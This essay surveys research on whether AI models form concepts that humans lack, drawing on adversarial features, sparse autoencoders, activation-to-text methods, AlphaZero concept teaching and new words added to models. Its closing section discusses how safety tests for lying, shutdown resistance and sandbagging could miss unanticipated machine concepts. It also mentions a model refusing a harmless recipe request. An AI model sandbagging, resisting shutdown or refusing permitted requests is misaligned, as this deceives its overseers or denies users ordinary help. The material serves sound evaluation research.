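Let *Z* be the set of all states that some part of a network can be in. Every property corresponds to a subset of *Z*, the set of states that have it. A description is a finite string of symbols, which may mix ordinary language, mathematics and computer code. Descriptions are countable, meaning that they can all be put on one endless list, for example with the shortest first and strings of equal length in alphabetical order.

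Pierucci and colleagues first treat *Z* as infinite, as it would be if activations could take any value on a continuous scale. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the subsets of an infinite set don't fit on any list. Suppose somebody claims that the descriptions *d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃ and so on cover every property. Take an endless sequence of states *z*₁, *z*₂, *z*₃ and define a new property *D* by the rule

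*z*ₙ has *D* if and only if *z*ₙ does not have the property that *d*ₙ describes.

*D* differs from the first description on *z*₁, from the second on *z*₂, and so on, so nothing on the list describes *D*.

A real network has only finitely many states, because computers store activations with limited precision. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a gap remains in the length of descriptions. Any set of states can be described by listing its members, but the list might be far too long to write. For example, ten activations stored in 16 bits each have 2¹⁶⁰ possible states, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. *N* states have 2ᴺ subsets, each corresponding to a property, but there are fewer than 2ᵏ descriptions shorter than *k* bits. Nearly all properties of those ten activations therefore need descriptions of more than 10⁴⁸ bits.

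Properties like these can't be machine concepts, because no network could compute them. The eight billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B take up about 16 gigabytes, or 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits, and together with a short program they define every feature the model uses. The infinite version of the argument has a similar problem. Pierucci and colleagues want to study representations that researchers can locate and change, but the argument's descriptions include coordinates and code, so nobody could designate a property that none of them describes.

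However, the weights don't specify what a feature is about, and counting can't show whether it also has a short description in familiar terms. Pierucci and colleagues also point to theorems showing that large enough networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, under conditions that don't include being intelligible to humans. But these theorems concern what some network could compute, not what training produces. Pierucci and colleagues say that whether trained models contain such representations is an empirical question.

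### Criteria for a candidate

To answer it, they propose looking for internal structures that meet three criteria:

1. Researchers can find the same structure again across a defined range of contexts.
2. Intervening on it changes the model's computation or behaviour.
3. The available labelling methods give a weak or unstable account of it, although the structure itself is stable.

A candidate concept is stronger if independent methods recover it and if changing it has more specific effects than an equally large random change. Pierucci and colleagues also want researchers to find candidates in one set of data and test them on another, because searching enough features and outcomes will turn up striking coincidences.

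The paper reports no confirmed case of a concept without a human counterpart, and its examples are hypothetical. One is a "syntactic braid", which would track a relation among clause depth, word position, punctuation and sentence length that matches no grammatical category. The paper discusses events from September 2026, so other researchers have had only weeks to apply its criteria. The closest to a confirmed case is still AlphaZero's chess concepts, which grandmasters learned.

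The third criterion is hard to apply because the result depends on the people doing the labelling as well as on the feature. The coffee feature in Llama, for example, might have seemed to be a concept without a human counterpart until someone thought of trying the word "coffin".

Researchers could plant concepts in a model to estimate how often the usual labelling methods miss ones that humans can describe. For example, they could train a small model to treat words with a prime number of letters differently when they follow a comma, then check whether the methods find the rule. If the methods often miss planted concepts that anyone could define in a sentence, then a failed label is weak evidence that a feature has no human counterpart.

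### Image features that people do not use

The best-known indirect evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model go wrong. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes a standard case in which noise too faint for people to notice makes an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the classifier is often responding to something real in such cases, not just malfunctioning.

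The cleanest experiment by Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, deer and trucks. They altered each photograph slightly until a classifier took it for the next class on a fixed list, then labeled it as that class. A picture that anyone would call a cat now had the label "deer". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got about 44% right, where guessing would get 10% and normal training about 95%. The network must have learned this from patterns too faint for people to see, since the visible content of the training pictures would have taught it the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues called such patterns non-robust features. They predict what is in a picture, but tiny changes can reverse them.

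Freiesleben takes this as evidence that networks learn non-human concepts as well as human ones. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that standard, a concept can be non-human just because nobody has needed it. His example is a texture typical of sweaters, which predicts sweaters well although people recognise them in other ways. Someone who studied knitwear closely could probably learn to see it. Freiesleben says it is an open question whether people could understand these concepts, but he speculates that useful concepts people don't use greatly outnumber those they do.

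Later work has weakened the case for non-human concepts. Preetum Nakkiran replied to Ilyas and colleagues in the same year by constructing adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are just errors. In 2023 Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of slightly altered pictures and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People were more likely than chance to choose the one altered to make a network classify it as a cat, even when the changes were very small. They seem to be somewhat sensitive to these patterns, even if they can't say what they are responding to.

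Some of the other features that networks use and people don't are easy to name. When Geirhos and colleagues gave classifiers a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, the classifiers tended to label it an elephant. People saw a cat, although they also know what elephant skin looks like.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs a model's activity perfectly, and the part it misses might contain concepts that nobody has labelled. Engels and colleagues (2024) called this part dark matter and found that they could predict about half of it from the original activity with a linear formula. Larger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones, so the missing part wasn't just a random sample of features that a larger one would pick up. The half that the researchers couldn't predict seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features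 than the other half.

An autoencoder can also have trouble with a concept because of its shape. In another 2024 study, Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to calculate, for example, which day comes four days after Saturday. A researcher who saw only fragments of this circle in a dictionary could easily mistake them for parts of an unfamiliar concept. Pierucci and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bhalla and colleagues of how well sparse autoencoders recover curved structures like this one. Until methods can recover such structures reliably, the size of the error is a poor guide to how much of a model's activity lacks a human counterpart. The contents of the dictionaries also vary with the random seed.

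### Turning activity into text

Natural language can express much more than a fixed dictionary of features, so it offers another way to test how much of a model's activity people can describe. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model to work together. One copy receives a single activation and writes a text of fewer than 500 tokens about it. The other reads only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards them for a close match. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

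FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (variance of the original activations)

A system that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Both copies first trained on ordinary summaries of passages, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training on three Claude models raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The texts capture some of what a model is doing. When Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the text for the end of the line suggested that the model was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in this text, along with related words, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's activations. This worked about half the time, and the model's most common rhymes were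 then "mouse" and "house".

At a score of 0.7, 30% of the variance is missing, but not all of that variance is inexpressible. For example, a text that says "very likely" loses the difference between 0.93 and 0.96, although both numbers are intelligible. The texts also have to be short, and the scores were still improving with more training, so the two copies had not yet learned to convey some of what was missing. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more informative text. Opus 4.6 scored lower than the two Claude Haiku models throughout, but its texts did best on four of the five tests of whether they revealed known information.

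The other 70% isn't proof of shared concepts, because the first copy writes for another copy of the same model. A text can let that second copy recover an activation without describing what the activation represents, much as the first few notes of a song can bring back the rest to someone who knows it. The texts sometimes quote the original passage word for word. In Cappelen and Dever's story, the text "as with the patients in ward six and the geese" might let a second copy of the system recover the unknown factor exactly, but a doctor couldn't tell from it what the factor is.

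Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly, which suggests that the scores depended mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. However, many specific claims in the texts were false. One claim named a particular source, but the passage, which was about Korean historical records, never mentioned it. Claims about the general theme were more reliable.

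In early runs without the training on summaries, some texts became garbled while the score went up, so the training objective evidently doesn't require readable language. But garbled messages don't show that the concepts behind them are alien. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Kottur and colleagues in which AI agents developed a code that worked almost perfectly in a cooperative game but was hard for people to interpret. The agents used it to talk about the colours, shapes and styles of simple objects.

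### What a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to separate the part of a model's activity that it is ready to put into words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activity there affects the activity at the end of the network, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts:

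*J* = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in activity at this layer)

Each entry in the activity can affect every entry in the final activity, so *J* is a table of numbers. Combining *J* with the step that turns the final activity into a score for each token gives one direction per token in the model's vocabulary. The more strongly the "spider" direction is present, the more disposed the model is, on average, to output "spider" now or later. The J-space consists of the patterns that are sums of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

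These directions affect the model's reasoning as well as the words it outputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The "spider" direction is active in the middle of the network, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with the "ant" direction, the model answered 6.

The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activity. Some of what the model uses without the J-space is plainly human, so the remaining 90% or more isn't necessarily thought that can't be put into words. In one test, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, though "past" never appeared among the words it was ready to say. "Past" did appear when Gurnee and colleagues asked when the events took place. In another test, the model had to break lines at about the right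 length. No numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. When asked for the length, the model answered 46, and the same swap changed this answer to 65.

Even the representation of a familiar concept lies mostly outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activity while asking it about various ordinary concepts, then subtracted what the recordings had in common to get a pattern for each concept. Only 6 to 7% of the variance of a typical concept's pattern was in the J-space. The method also gives directions only for single tokens, and many ordinary concepts take several tokens to name.

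An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues provides some evidence against wordless reasoning. They gave the model 90 questions that, like the one about spiders, have an unstated intermediate step. They built a pattern for each intermediate concept without using the J-space directions, and then swapped parts of it. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger part outside changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when they stopped the swapped concept from re-entering the J-space. The answers clearly depended mostly on verbalizable content. But they had chosen questions whose intermediate steps have names, such as China, so the experiment couldn't have found a step without a name.

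If a model uses concepts that people lack, they may be more likely to occur in its routine processing than in its J-space. Anthropic, which develops Claude, says the J-space isn't involved in speaking fluently, recalling simple facts or using correct grammar. People also follow many rules they can't state. English speakers say "a big red barn" and not "a red big barn", and most couldn't explain why. But linguists have described the rule, so others may be able to describe a distinction that a system can't report.

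### Agreement between models

Independently trained models often develop similar representations. Huh and colleagues (2024) propose that as models become more capable, they approach a shared statistical representation of reality, even if they learned different tasks from different kinds of data. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Some researchers think the similarity arises because there is a best way to represent the world, which capable systems tend to discover. If people have discovered much of it too, machine concepts should mostly match ours.

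One test by Huh and colleagues measures whether two models treat the same things as similar. Suppose two models represent the same thousand scenes, one from photographs and the other from captions. For each scene, we list the ten other scenes that each model represents as most similar to it. If the two lists share four scenes, the score for that scene is 0.4. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score in this comparison was only about 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the remaining difference was mostly noise.

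Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that such measures must account for model size, which can make two networks look more alike than they are. After correcting for this, they found much weaker evidence that models converge on the same overall arrangement, although models still tended to place the same items near each other. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Two models might both place poodles near spaniels and trumpets near trombones, but differ in whether they place dogs closer to trumpets or to trees.

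Agreeing on which things are similar doesn't determine where one category ends and the next begins. Two people can agree that turquoise is close to both blue and green, although one calls it blue and the other green. Models could therefore share many judgements of similarity and still have concepts that only partly overlap.

Models can also agree with each other while disagreeing with people. An image altered to fool one classifier often fools another trained separately, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute to both having learned similar non-robust features. Language models may resemble each other for similar reasons, because developers train them on much of the same text with much the same methods.

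Some evidence connects shared representations with human ones. Pierucci and colleagues mention the hypothesis that features found in many independently trained networks are especially likely to match activity in the human brain. They also describe the Principal Odor Map, a neural network's arrangement of odorous molecules that preserves the relationships people perceive between smells and predicts responses in distantly related animal species. This makes it more plausible that different systems can arrive at some of the same distinctions. But a match with brain activity would not be enough to show that people have the concept, since brains register many things that people can't recognise or report.

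Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between machine and human understanding to grow as machines overtake us, though they accept that the two may have seemed to converge while machines were catching up. This may be right, but better performance doesn't have to come from new concepts. For example, a calculator multiplies much faster than any person, and we know exactly what it is doing.

### The selection problem

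Researchers who look inside models have so far mostly found familiar concepts. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe has room for many other civilisations but we have found no sign of any. Their explanation is that researchers have mostly used methods that can detect only human concepts.

In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues published a method called testing with concept activation vectors. A researcher trains a probe for a concept, such as the colour red, and measures how moving the network's activity along the probe's direction changes the network's output. Kim and colleagues used the method to show that a classifier relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines. But Freiesleben points out that the method can't reveal which non-human concepts a network relies on, because it depends on probes that need labelled examples.

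Researchers who start without labels also tend to report what they recognise. Barez and colleagues describe researchers in 2015 and 2016 who inspected individual neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, line lengths and brackets. If another neuron had tracked something they had no concept for, they would probably have passed over it as unintelligible. Researchers also often judge sparse autoencoders by how many of their features have coherent labels.

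The standard for accepting a human label can also be very low. Freiesleben's own standard, which is much like the first two of Harding's tests, is that part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept applies, and if removing or changing it affects the concept's role in the model's predictions. He uses these conditions to criticise network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. People outline objects and other features in images, and the method compares each outline with the region where a unit of the network is most active. The score is the area the two regions share, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose an outlined airplane and an active region each cover 100 pixels and share 8. Together they cover 192 pixels, so the score is 8/192, or just over 4%, which is enough for the method to count the unit as an airplane detector.

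The best examples Bau and colleagues showed scored only about 30%. In the network they considered most interpretable, only a small fraction of units passed the 4% threshold for any concept, and up to 37 units counted as airplane detectors. In a follow-up study, removing units had little effect on overall performance but reduced it on particular classes by about 8% on average. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably don't represent human concepts in single units.

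This doesn't mean the units represent non-human concepts. Network dissection can miss a human concept, because a network could represent airplanes through a pattern spread over many units, none of which matches the outline. It can also report a human concept where there is none, because with a threshold this low, a unit could be labeled "airplane" even if it tracked something that only occasionally overlaps with airplanes.

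The selection problem explains why we might have missed machine concepts without human counterparts, but it is not evidence that they exist. We should also expect familiar findings if such concepts are rare, especially in models that learned from human writing. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to choose features at random, confirm by intervention that the model uses them, and report how many nobody could label. They would then have to compare this figure with how often the same people failed to label planted concepts and, as far as possible, exclude noise and mixtures.

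It might also help to study models that learn from something other than language. Pierucci and colleagues suggest electronic noses, in which a network learns from the combined responses of several gas sensors over time. Such a network could tell apart two samples that smell identical to everyone. A chemist might still be able to identify the difference, for instance that one sample contained more carbon monoxide, which people can't smell.

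## Learning or borrowing a concept that cannot be translated

If the chemist fails, and the electronic nose relies on a distinction that no human term expresses, people may still be able to use it. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever describe two routes. Bridging pairs the machine's concept with a human concept close enough to stand in for it. Integration makes the machine's concept one of ours, so that people can use it in their own language. Researchers have tried something like integration by teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters and by adding new words to language models.

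### Bridging

The easiest ways to bridge two concepts rely on similarity. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of the philosophy of language, thought it unlikely that two people who use the same name attach exactly the same sense to it, but they can communicate if the senses are similar. Others rely on a shared part. A written description of a painting can capture only part of what the painting shows. In the story about falling lifespans, doctors might notice that heat stress accounts for most of the patients, the birds and the spell of high pressure, and use it in place of the unknown factor.

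If no human concept resembles or overlaps with the machine's, Cappelen and Dever suggest looking at what the machine's concept does. For example, "ouch" expresses pain while "I am in pain" describes it, so neither translates the other, but someone who treats every "ouch" as a report of pain will understand people well enough. A mapping like this pairs things that play corresponding roles. But a role can be very general. The lifespan factor raises the system's forecasts of early death, so the human concept with the corresponding role might be "cause of early death". That doesn't help the doctors, because they already knew that something was causing early deaths.

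How good a bridge has to be depends on its use. If heat stress agreed with the system in 90 of 100 cases, a health department could plan with it, but a doctor shouldn't rely on it to treat a particular patient. Someone also has to keep checking the bridge, because two concepts can agree on every case so far and disagree on the next, as green and grue do.

### Two kinds of deference

The quickest way to integrate a concept is to introduce a word, such as "gloobish", and let the machine determine its meaning. Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways of doing this, semantic and metasemantic deference.

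In semantic deference, "gloobish" is only shorthand for whatever makes the system's red light flash. Similarly, a person who knows no Greek can stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean. The stipulation works, but the person still doesn't know that the words are about anger. Cappelen and Dever point out that quoting the Greek would work just as well.

In metasemantic deference, "gloobish" would mean the property itself. People rely on each other this way all the time. Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he argued that his word "elm" still meant elms because he relied on people who could. His statements about elms were about the trees, not the experts.

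The difference matters if the machine changes. Suppose engineers retrain the system and its red light now flashes for left-handed people. With semantic deference, left-handed people are now gloobish, because they have the feature the system picks out. With metasemantic deference, they are not, and people can say that the retrained system no longer detects gloobishness. So only metasemantic deference gives people a concept they could use to criticise the machine.

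Borrowing a machine's concept by deference is also much harder to achieve. Cappelen and Dever doubt that an AI system is the kind of thing people can defer to, and they worry that deference may fix meanings only between human languages. A machine's contents might need some other kind of deference, or no kind might work.

People may be able to avoid both worries by treating the machine as an instrument. In the seventeenth century, Robert Boyle tested for acids by seeing whether a liquid turned syrup of violets red. Chemists could use "acid" for the property behind the colour change long before they knew what it was, and without assuming that the syrup understood acids. But this works only if a single property is behind the results. If the red light flashes for two unrelated reasons, there is no single property for "gloobish" to name. Some neurons fire on unrelated inputs because they respond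 to a mixture of concepts, so researchers would have to rule out such mixtures before borrowing the word.

Even if metasemantic deference succeeded, people could talk about gloobish patients but not recognise one, just as Putnam could talk about elms but not recognise one. To recognise a gloobish patient, they would have to learn the concept from cases, as Kuhn's bilinguals learn a second vocabulary.

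### From move 37 to AlphaZero

The usual example of machine knowledge that people lack is AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) also uses this example, but lists three possible sources of superhuman play: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. Researchers can't tell from a single move which of these produced it, and a player who memorised move 37 would have learned a move but not the idea behind it. To find a concept, researchers need many positions in which the same idea matters, and they need new positions to show that somebody has learned it.

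Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, which combines a network with a search. The network takes in a chess position, lists promising moves, and estimates who is winning. The search then follows those moves several steps ahead.

They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, because they wanted concepts from late in its training. In each position, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with inferior lines. They then looked for a direction *v* in the network's activity such that, at every step *t*,

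*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ

Here *z*⁺ₜ is the activity *t* moves into the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ is the activity at the same point in an inferior line. For example, suppose the activity consists of two numbers, which are (3, 1) and then (4, 2) in the preferred line, and (1, 2) and then (2, 5) in the inferior line. The direction (1, 0) satisfies the condition, because 3 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 2, but (0, 1) does not. Among the directions that worked, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to make most entries zero. An all-zero direction would satisfy the formula as written, so they presumably also required a minimum gap. For plans meant to prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

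Many of the directions Schut and colleagues found represented concepts that chess players already had, or applied to only one position. The researchers therefore used two filters. One tested whether a concept could be taught. As the student, they used the latest version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version about the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained the student to imitate AlphaZero's choices in some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

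To test for novelty, they compared the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games with its activity on positions from grandmasters' games. They tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in each set, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error. This removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

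The novelty filter measures what grandmasters play, which may differ from what they know. If grandmasters understood a plan but considered it too risky, it would rarely appear in their games and could count as new.

### Teaching the grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, whom Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) thank by name in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study. Each player received a different set of three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. They first chose moves without help, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally chose moves in new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

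| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, which fits 7 out of 16 better than 7 out of 15. Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

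One concept involved provoking a weakness that becomes important much later. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, so that Black would chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's new position exposes Black's king, which later lets White give up a queen for a bishop and a knight. If the pawn hasn't moved, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before being taught it and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues try to describe the concept in words, but they admit that the description may not capture it and that what its examples have in common may be unclear.

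The evidence for learning is weaker than the table suggests. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. That error looks too small, because with eight concepts up, two down and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the ordinary standard error across 13 concepts can't be less than about 0.3. If the error were close to that minimum, a gain of 0.85 would still be fairly unlikely to arise by chance. A cruder test that counts only the direction of change gives weaker evidence. If improvement and decline were equally likely, there would be about a 1 in 18 chance that at least eight of the ten concepts that changed would improve.

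Schut and colleagues assigned the puzzles to the two rounds at random, but with so few puzzles, one round could easily have been harder by chance. They describe no comparison group, and the grandmasters may have improved partly because AlphaZero's solutions encouraged them to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that players at this level already look for moves that are not obvious. Comparing these players with a second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's lines in unrelated positions would have tested that reply.

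They did run such a comparison with the student network. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped it much less than training on a concept's positions. But students trained on a concept's positions also did better on random positions than students trained on random ones. So some of what the students learned from the concept's positions was probably general chess skill, and the same may be true of the grandmasters.

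The teachability filter also limits what the study shows about machine concepts in general. Schut and colleagues selected concepts that a network could learn from examples, then found that people could probably learn most of them the same way. This result doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. It also doesn't show that the other 97.6% are beyond us, since many of those directions were familiar or applied to a single position. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero, so a concept might pass the filter because it suits that kind of network, whether or not it suits people.

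### New words for language models

The chess study used puzzles to avoid needing a common language. Hewitt and colleagues instead add a word to a language model's vocabulary. A model stores every word or piece of a word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers create an embedding for the new word, put the word into ordinary prompts, and pair each prompt with a response they want and one they don't. They then train the embedding to make the wanted responses more likely. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

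Two of their experiments teach human concepts to Google's Gemma model. When they used ordinary English to ask for several hundred words, the model never met the length requirements in their tests. It met them much more often when they replaced "ensure" in the request with a new word. When the model had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding the right number. A second new word, which stood for diversity, made its guesses much more varied.

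In the third experiment, the concept passes from machine to human. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma answer each question several times and score its own answers. They then trained a new word, *good*ₘ, to favour the highest-scoring answers over the lowest-scoring ones. Gemma's average score for its responses was 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt requested "extremely *good*ₘ" answers and 3.2 when it requested "extremely not *good*ₘ" ones. The *good*ₘ answers used rich, effusive language. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was not *good*ₘ, the model refused, saying the ingredients might be hazardous. People can learn from this that the model gives refusals low scores. But the difference in scores is small, and Hewitt and colleagues give no score for the ordinary word "good", so it is hard to tell how much the new word adds. They also accept that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding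 it.

A follow-up takes the obvious next step and asks the model what its new words mean. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words on a small Gemma model for seven kinds of answer and then asked the model to define them, although it had never seen a definition. To check a definition, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured

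share of gap closed = (score with definition − normal score) / (score of training examples − normal score)

If the definition has no effect, the share is 0%, and if it makes the answers score like the training examples, it is 100%.

| Kind of answer | New word | Long definition | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
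| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |

Another model, Gemini, wrote the long definitions by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions. Most of them worked about as well as the words, but the definition for frequent use of "like" did much worse. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemma used "like" more often in its answers without mentioning it, and that Gemini may have picked up this habit from the answers rather than a description of it.

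The synonyms were often misleading. Each new word began as a copy of an existing word's embedding, and many synonyms fit that starting word rather than what the new word did after training. For example, the word for frequent use of "like" began as "single", and the model's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single".

Other synonyms look wrong to people but work on models, and Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. In an informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the new word it had learned for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for Gemini, which had never learned the new word, fell from 37 to 4. Gemma used "lack" in an unfamiliar way, but brevity is a familiar concept, and researchers could work out the word's effect by counting sentences.

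One word in the follow-up comes closer to a concept that people can't describe. It stood for responses to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference response. With this word in the prompt, 67% of Gemma's responses met the condition, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples. This shows that one model can acquire a fairly obscure standard from another. It doesn't show that words teach better than examples, because the word received far more training than five examples could provide. A person can use the word to get responses that meet the standard more often without knowing anything about what Gemini favours.

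### Whether success shows the same concept

People can appear to use a machine's concept successfully while relying on a different one. The grandmasters already had many similar concepts to draw on. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that probes could detect many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues also linked the concept in the bishop puzzle to familiar ones such as space and recapturing pieces. They suggest that AlphaZero may differ from people mainly in which concepts it applies to a position, since it gives less weight to the value of the pieces and switches more easily between the two sides of the board. A grandmaster who learned only to care less about losing pieces might score better on the new puzzles without having learned a new concept.

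The scores can also misrepresent what individual players understood. Schut and colleagues describe a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move before being taught the concept, but missed the queen move meant to follow it and later failed another puzzle for the same concept. The first answer counted as correct although the player had only part of the idea. Grandmasters also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final round but chose another, and these answers counted as wrong. In one position, AlphaZero forced a draw. The grandmaster understood why but called the move a mistake in practice, because other moves would have given a human opponent chances to go wrong. This player had a different goal from AlphaZero's but may still have fully understood its idea.

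A better test would use positions where the nearby concept and the machine's concept lead to different moves. The bishop puzzle suggests one such pair. The queen sacrifice is good with Black's pawn in its new position but loses with the pawn on its original square. A player who had merely become bolder would be tempted to sacrifice in both positions, while one who had learned what AlphaZero's concept depends on would sacrifice only in the first. The test would need many such pairs, and it would have to limit thinking time because grandmasters might otherwise work out the answer by calculation.

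Definitions that models give raise the same problem. The definition of the word for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, so it produced answers that scored as even more wrong than the training examples. The definition was to give random words or characters, leave sentences incomplete and make spelling mistakes. This leaves out wrong answers such as "Paris is the capital of Italy", which is neither random nor misspelled. Similarly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in 2026 that texts from which one copy of a model could rebuild another copy's activity contained many false claims.

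People don't always need exactly the same concept, however. A similar one may be enough to give them new ideas for playing chess. But the grandmasters had not yet learned enough to predict what AlphaZero would do, since they still missed its move in more than half of the final puzzles.

### The grades these experiments reach

The chess study gives modest evidence for concepts in grade (c), which people can learn from examples but not define. Some of the study's concepts may belong in grade (a) instead, if the players learned only a change of priorities that somebody could state in a sentence.

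Most of the words in the language-model experiments stand for concepts in (a). Researchers described brevity, flattery and the others in plain English before they trained the words, so these concepts already had human counterparts. The two exceptions are *good*ₘ and the word for what Gemini assigns high probability. People can designate these two concepts by the procedures that produced the training data, and the new words make the concepts convenient to use in a prompt. But this is semantic deference, which belongs in (e) with other designations. People can form only a rough label for *good*ₘ from the examples of high-scoring answers and refusals.

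None of these experiments involved writing out a definition too long to use, as (b) would require. None tested whether people can make a word mean what a machine means by it, so it is still unclear whether any concept falls under (d). Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that a network could learn from examples, so they could not have found one that nobody can learn that way.

They could still look for concepts that networks can learn and people can't. They gave the grandmasters a fixed amount of time, but suggest that future players could have more and could try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies. The best concepts to start with would be the five on which the grandmasters didn't improve. If players still couldn't recognise one of these in new positions after months of practice, while each new student network learned it quickly, that would be the first experimental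 sign of a concept below (c).

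## Evaluating and auditing a model whose concepts the assessor lacks

A chess player might spend months learning a model's concepts, but a company that wants to release a model can't wait that long, so it tests what the model does. Assessors set up situations in which the model might lie, seek power, resist shutdown or help someone build a weapon, and they record what happens. They can do this without learning any of the model's concepts, so concepts without human counterparts may seem to make no difference to assessment.

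### Categories chosen in advance

Pierucci and colleagues think that such concepts could make a difference. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A test looks for a property that somebody specified in advance.
2. A machine concept that matches none of the specified properties could still affect what a model does.
3. So a model could pass every test while some causes of its behaviour remain unexamined.

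Pierucci and colleagues describe a problem of "construct completeness". Psychologists use the word "construct" for whatever a test is supposed to measure, such as anxiety. In AI testing, one construct is sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than one can. An assessor tests for it by checking whether a model's scores fall when it has a reason to appear less capable, and the result is evidence about sandbagging and not much else. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a machine concept that relates oversight, the available tools, uncertainty and progress on the task. It might strongly influence what a model does, but nobody would have written a test for it.

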